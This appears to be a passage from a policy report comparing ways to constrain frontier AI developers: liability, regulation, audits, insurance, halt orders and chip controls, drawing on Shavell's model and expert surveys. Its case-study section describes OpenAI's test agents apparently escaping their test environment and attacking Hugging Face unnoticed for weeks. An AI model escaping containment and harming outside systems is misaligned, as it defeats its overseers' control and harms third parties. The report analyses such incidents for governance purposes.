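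Shavell's earlier paper, *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation* (1983), puts this trade-off into mathematics. A company subject only to liability chooses its spending on precautions, *x*, to minimise:

*x* + *p*(*x*) × *q* × min(*h*, *y*)

Here *p*(*x*) is the chance of an accident when the company spends *x*, and *q* is the chance that victims sue. The last term is the smaller of the harm, *h*, and the company's assets, *y*. Society bears the whole harm, so the best level of spending for society minimises *x* + *p*(*x*) × *h*. The company spends too little if it might escape a lawsuit or can't pay in full.

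Suppose a developer that spends *x* million dollars on safety has a 1 in (100 + *x*) chance of a disaster, so spending $100 million cuts the chance from 1% to 0.5%. A disaster would cost $40 billion at a safer developer and $1.96 trillion at a riskier one. Each can pay up to $90 billion, and victims always sue.

| | Safer developer spends | Riskier developer spends | Average cost per developer, including expected harm |
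|---|---|---|---|
| Best possible | $100 million | $1.3 billion | $1.5 billion |
| Liability alone | $100 million | $200 million | $3.5 billion |
| One standard for both | $900 million | $900 million | $1.9 billion |
| Standard and liability together | $900 million | $900 million | $1.9 billion |

The standard makes the safer developer spend nine times too much and lets the riskier one spend $400 million too little. The standard still does much better than liability, because the riskier developer couldn't pay the full damages it would owe. Adding liability doesn't change what either developer spends, because the standard already requires more than either would spend to avoid damages.

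If the riskier developer could pay $1.44 trillion, liability alone would make it spend $1.1 billion, and officials could relax the standard for the safer one. Shavell proves more generally that using both tools is best unless the threat of damages is very weak. For harms that AI developers can pay for, liability is therefore a useful addition to rules, but it adds little for a catastrophe.

Officials can also know things that companies don't. Governments have their own classified tests of hacking ability, and a regulator that receives incident reports from every developer could notice a pattern that no single company would see. In an extension of the model, the regulator knows part of the risk and the companies may underestimate it, which strengthens the case for regulation.

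A developer's chance of escaping a lawsuit depends on the kind of harm. As van der Merwe and colleagues point out, a victim of misuse may never learn that AI was involved. If victims sued only one time in ten, a developer that could pay $90 billion would act as if it had $9 billion at stake. An accident with a hosted model is easier to trace because the developer usually has logs, and California sued OpenAI about four months after the Hugging Face breach. The chance of escaping a lawsuit is therefore a stronger reason to regulate misuse than accidents.

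Liability usually costs less to enforce than regulation, because courts examine a company's care only after harm occurs, while officials ordinarily check compliance whether or not anyone has been harmed (Shavell 2012, *A Fundamental Enforcement Cost Advantage of the Negligence Rule over Regulation*). This argument for liability is fairly weak for frontier developers, since there are only a handful of them and even constant monitoring would cost each a few million dollars a year. It is much stronger for the businesses that deploy their models, since there are many thousands of them and inspecting them all would be very expensive.

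Shavell's model overstates how well regulation works because it assumes that every company meets the standard. A developer may break a rule without any inspector noticing. Van der Merwe and colleagues argue that liability is especially useful in that situation, because the prospect of damages raises the expected cost of breaking the rule.

### What experts and forecasters expect

*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026), the largest recent survey, estimates how much good precautions could do overall. In late 2025, 272 experts answered questions over three rounds and could revise their answers after seeing one another's reasons. They estimated the chance that each of 24 risks would lead to a catastrophe, such as more than a million deaths or $100 billion in losses, within five years. They gave one estimate for a world that carries on as before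 and another for a world in which governments and organisations make "pragmatic and cost-effective efforts".

With those efforts, the average estimate fell from 21.5% to 12% for dangerous AI capabilities, from 21% to 12% for weapons and cyberattacks, and from 16.6% to 7% for reckless competition between developers. It fell less for concentrated power, from 18% to 11%. This suggests that experts think precautions can remove much of the danger but still leave a lot. The survey can't show which precautions matter, because it did not define the efforts and each expert may have imagined different policies.

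A narrower forecast from 2025 does test particular measures. Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards* asked 46 experts in biology and biosecurity how likely people were to cause an epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths in 2028. The median expert put the chance at 0.3%, or 1.25% if AI let half of non-experts make influenza virus. With that same AI capability, the estimate fell to 0.4% if governments required frontier models to stay closed, developers added protection against jailbreaks, and companies that make DNA to order had to screen customers and orders. Together, these measures would remove about nine-tenths of the added risk. However, the screening requirement applies to suppliers of biological material, which a law on AI developers would not cover.

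For an actual ranking of measures, the best source is still Uuk, Brouwer and colleagues (2024), in *Effective Mitigations for Systemic Risks from General-Purpose AI*. They invited 303 specialists in AI safety, critical infrastructure, democracy, weapons and discrimination, and 76 completed the survey. It asked how far they agreed that each of 27 measures would effectively reduce four kinds of risk. These measures did best across all four:

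- Between 70% and 91% agreed that reporting incidents and sharing security information would work, depending on the risk.
- Between 70% and 86% agreed on risk assessments before release.
- Between 62% and 87% agreed on outside audits before release, and almost two-thirds put these audits among their ten preferred measures.
- Between 66% and 75% agreed on protection for whistleblowers.

Agreement varied more, from 51% to 78%, for "intolerable risk thresholds", which an outside body would set and which would trigger an immediate halt if crossed.

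These percentages are the share of experts who expect each measure to help, so they don't show how large a benefit those experts expect. Respondents had to assume that the law required each measure, that companies carried it out well and that a competent regulator supervised it. The United States does not yet have such a regulator. Only 8% of respondents worked in industry. The list covered only things a developer can do, so it left out liability, insurance, licences and chip controls, though some respondents suggested fines and liability themselves.

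Experts can also be wrong about their own field. Most participants in the biology forecast expected AI to match a top team of virologists on a troubleshooting test only after 2030, but OpenAI's o3 model had already done so by April 2025. The Forecasting Research Institute's later study, *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, found that generalists with good forecasting records predicted the result of a laboratory trial more accurately than specialists in biosecurity or virology. Expert rankings are a reasonable guide to which measures are worth trying, but they are weak evidence that a measure works.

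### The Hugging Face breach as a test

Several constraints could have applied before the breach. OpenAI's own safety rules did apply, but they depended on the company knowing that its agents could get out of the test environment, and California alleges that it missed signs of this for weeks. An auditor could have found the weakness by examining the test environment. A training licence or a condition on buying chips could have required OpenAI to isolate its tests. Officials would then have needed proof of the isolation, and no American law required such proof.

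A requirement for approval before release would not have applied, because OpenAI had not released the model. Limits on customers' access were irrelevant because OpenAI was the only user, and export controls were aimed at other countries. The threat of liability existed beforehand but evidently wasn't enough. An insurer could have made isolation a condition of cover, but only if it had inspected the tests and OpenAI had needed the policy.

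A halt order or a cloud provider could have stopped the agents during the attack only if someone had recognised what was happening. OpenAI learned of it days later from Hugging Face. The only constraints fast enough were Hugging Face's own defences and automatic monitoring inside OpenAI. Hugging Face's defences had the advantage of not depending on information from OpenAI.

Incident reports, whistleblowing, lawsuits and OpenAI's own pauses could come only after the agents had acted. They depended on knowing what the agents had done, which outsiders could not work out without OpenAI's records. California's disclosure law did not require a report.

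*GPS-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for automated policy analysis, separates governance failures into those caused by missing information, by a rule's limited scope and by a lack of authority to act. In this case, officials lacked information while the attack was under way, release approval had the wrong scope, and an incident report would have given California no authority to stop the tests. Fixing only one of these problems would have helped very little.

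A different disaster would favour different constraints. If an outsider used a released model to grow a virus, approval before release and limits on access could act before the harm, while rules on test environments would be useless. The breach is therefore a good test of how well each constraint handles accidents inside a company, but it can't be used to rank the constraints in general.

### The constraints side by side

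The last column of the table covers how easily someone could undo a constraint, or a decision made under it, that turned out to be a mistake.

| Constraint | Point of action | Speed | Information needed | Main failure | Reversibility |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Company's own limits | Any stage | Immediate | Its own tests and logs | Competition; the company can drop the limit | Easy |
| Published plans and incident reports | Before release, and after an incident | Hours to weeks | Candid company records | Vague promises; narrow definitions | Easy, but published secrets stay public |
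| Audits | Any stage, usually on a schedule | Weeks to years | Unredacted records; access to models and staff | The auditor depends on its client | Easy; the auditor can correct its report |
| Licences and release approval | Before training or release | Weeks to years | Evidence that a model is safe, or that it is dangerous | No agreed test; political favour | A later approval can't restore lost time |
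| Halt orders | During training or use | Hours to days, once officials know | Evidence of an incident or an imminent danger | Officials learn too late | Easy for a hosted model, though customers lose service meanwhile |
| Bans | Before development | Years to enact | A definition that inspectors can apply | Hidden or foreign development | Needs a new law |
| Liability | As a threat beforehand; as payment after harm | Often years | Proof of cause, and usually of fault | Harm larger than the company can pay | Courts can correct awards on appeal |
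| Insurers and large customers | When they sign or renew a contract | Months | Past losses; inspections | Little catastrophe cover; few demands | Easy at renewal |
| Chip and cloud controls | Before training; a cloud provider can also act during it | Years for chips, hours for cloud | Sales records; customers' identities | Smuggling; more efficient training | Sales can resume, but buyers may have switched suppliers |
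| Limits on access | At release and afterwards | Immediate for a hosted model | Users' identities and behaviour | Someone publishes a comparable model | Easy to loosen; impossible to tighten for published weights |
| Deployers' controls | During use | Immediate | Knowledge of the deployer's own systems | Each deployer must act separately; criminals won't | Easy |

The fast constraints mostly depend on the developer, while those that outsiders control tend to be slow or to need information the developer holds. Combining constraints can give an outsider both the information and the power to act.

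### Combinations that help

Audits work well with halt orders. Under the FRONTIER Act, an assessor who discovered an imminent danger could not stop the model. The Secretary of Commerce could, but might not know of the danger without the assessor's warning.

Incident reports could help insurers price AI risk, which is hard to do with so few past losses. A report of a near miss would show which safeguards failed, but the anonymised totals that California plans to publish won't include that detail. The state could share it with insurers after removing company names, though there are so few developers that insurers might easily guess which one was involved.

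LawAI, a legal think tank, argues that transparency rules would also make liability and private contracting more effective. For example, a bank can write a developer's published promise into its contract with that developer.

Trout finds that insurance reduces harm best when liability law makes one party pay regardless of fault. The insurer then knows whose conduct to inspect, and the company can't avoid paying by blaming its supplier or customer.

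### Combinations that conflict

Protection from lawsuits can cancel the benefit of liability. Ball proposes shielding certified developers from liability for harm from customers' misuse. In Shavell's formula, this shield sets *q* to zero for that harm, so only the certifier's requirements still constrain developers. Van der Merwe and colleagues particularly oppose an unconditional shield like Section 230, the American law that protects online platforms from liability for what their users post.

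Penalties that a report might trigger discourage companies from reporting incidents. Under the AI Kill Switch Act, an incident can lead to a shutdown, so a company has a reason not to classify an event as one. A detailed report can also help victims win a lawsuit. American aviation reduces this problem with a confidential reporting system run by NASA. The aviation regulator can't use a pilot's report to punish the pilot, except for accidents and crimes, but it can still act on evidence it finds elsewhere. An AI law could similarly prevent a company's report from being used against it, while still letting victims sue using the company's logs.

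Secrecy can undermine disclosure even when there are good reasons for both. Limiting who knows how a model is protected makes the model harder to steal, but it also leaves fewer employees who could notice a broken promise. Strict confidentiality rules can make staff afraid to answer an outside evaluator's questions. The White House's unpublished testing framework has the same problem in government.

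Spreading AI development more widely can limit concentrated power, but LawAI's *Mapping AI Policy* (2026) warns that it may also make rules harder to enforce. For example, publishing a capable model's weights gives small companies access to it but puts it largely beyond the reach of halt orders.
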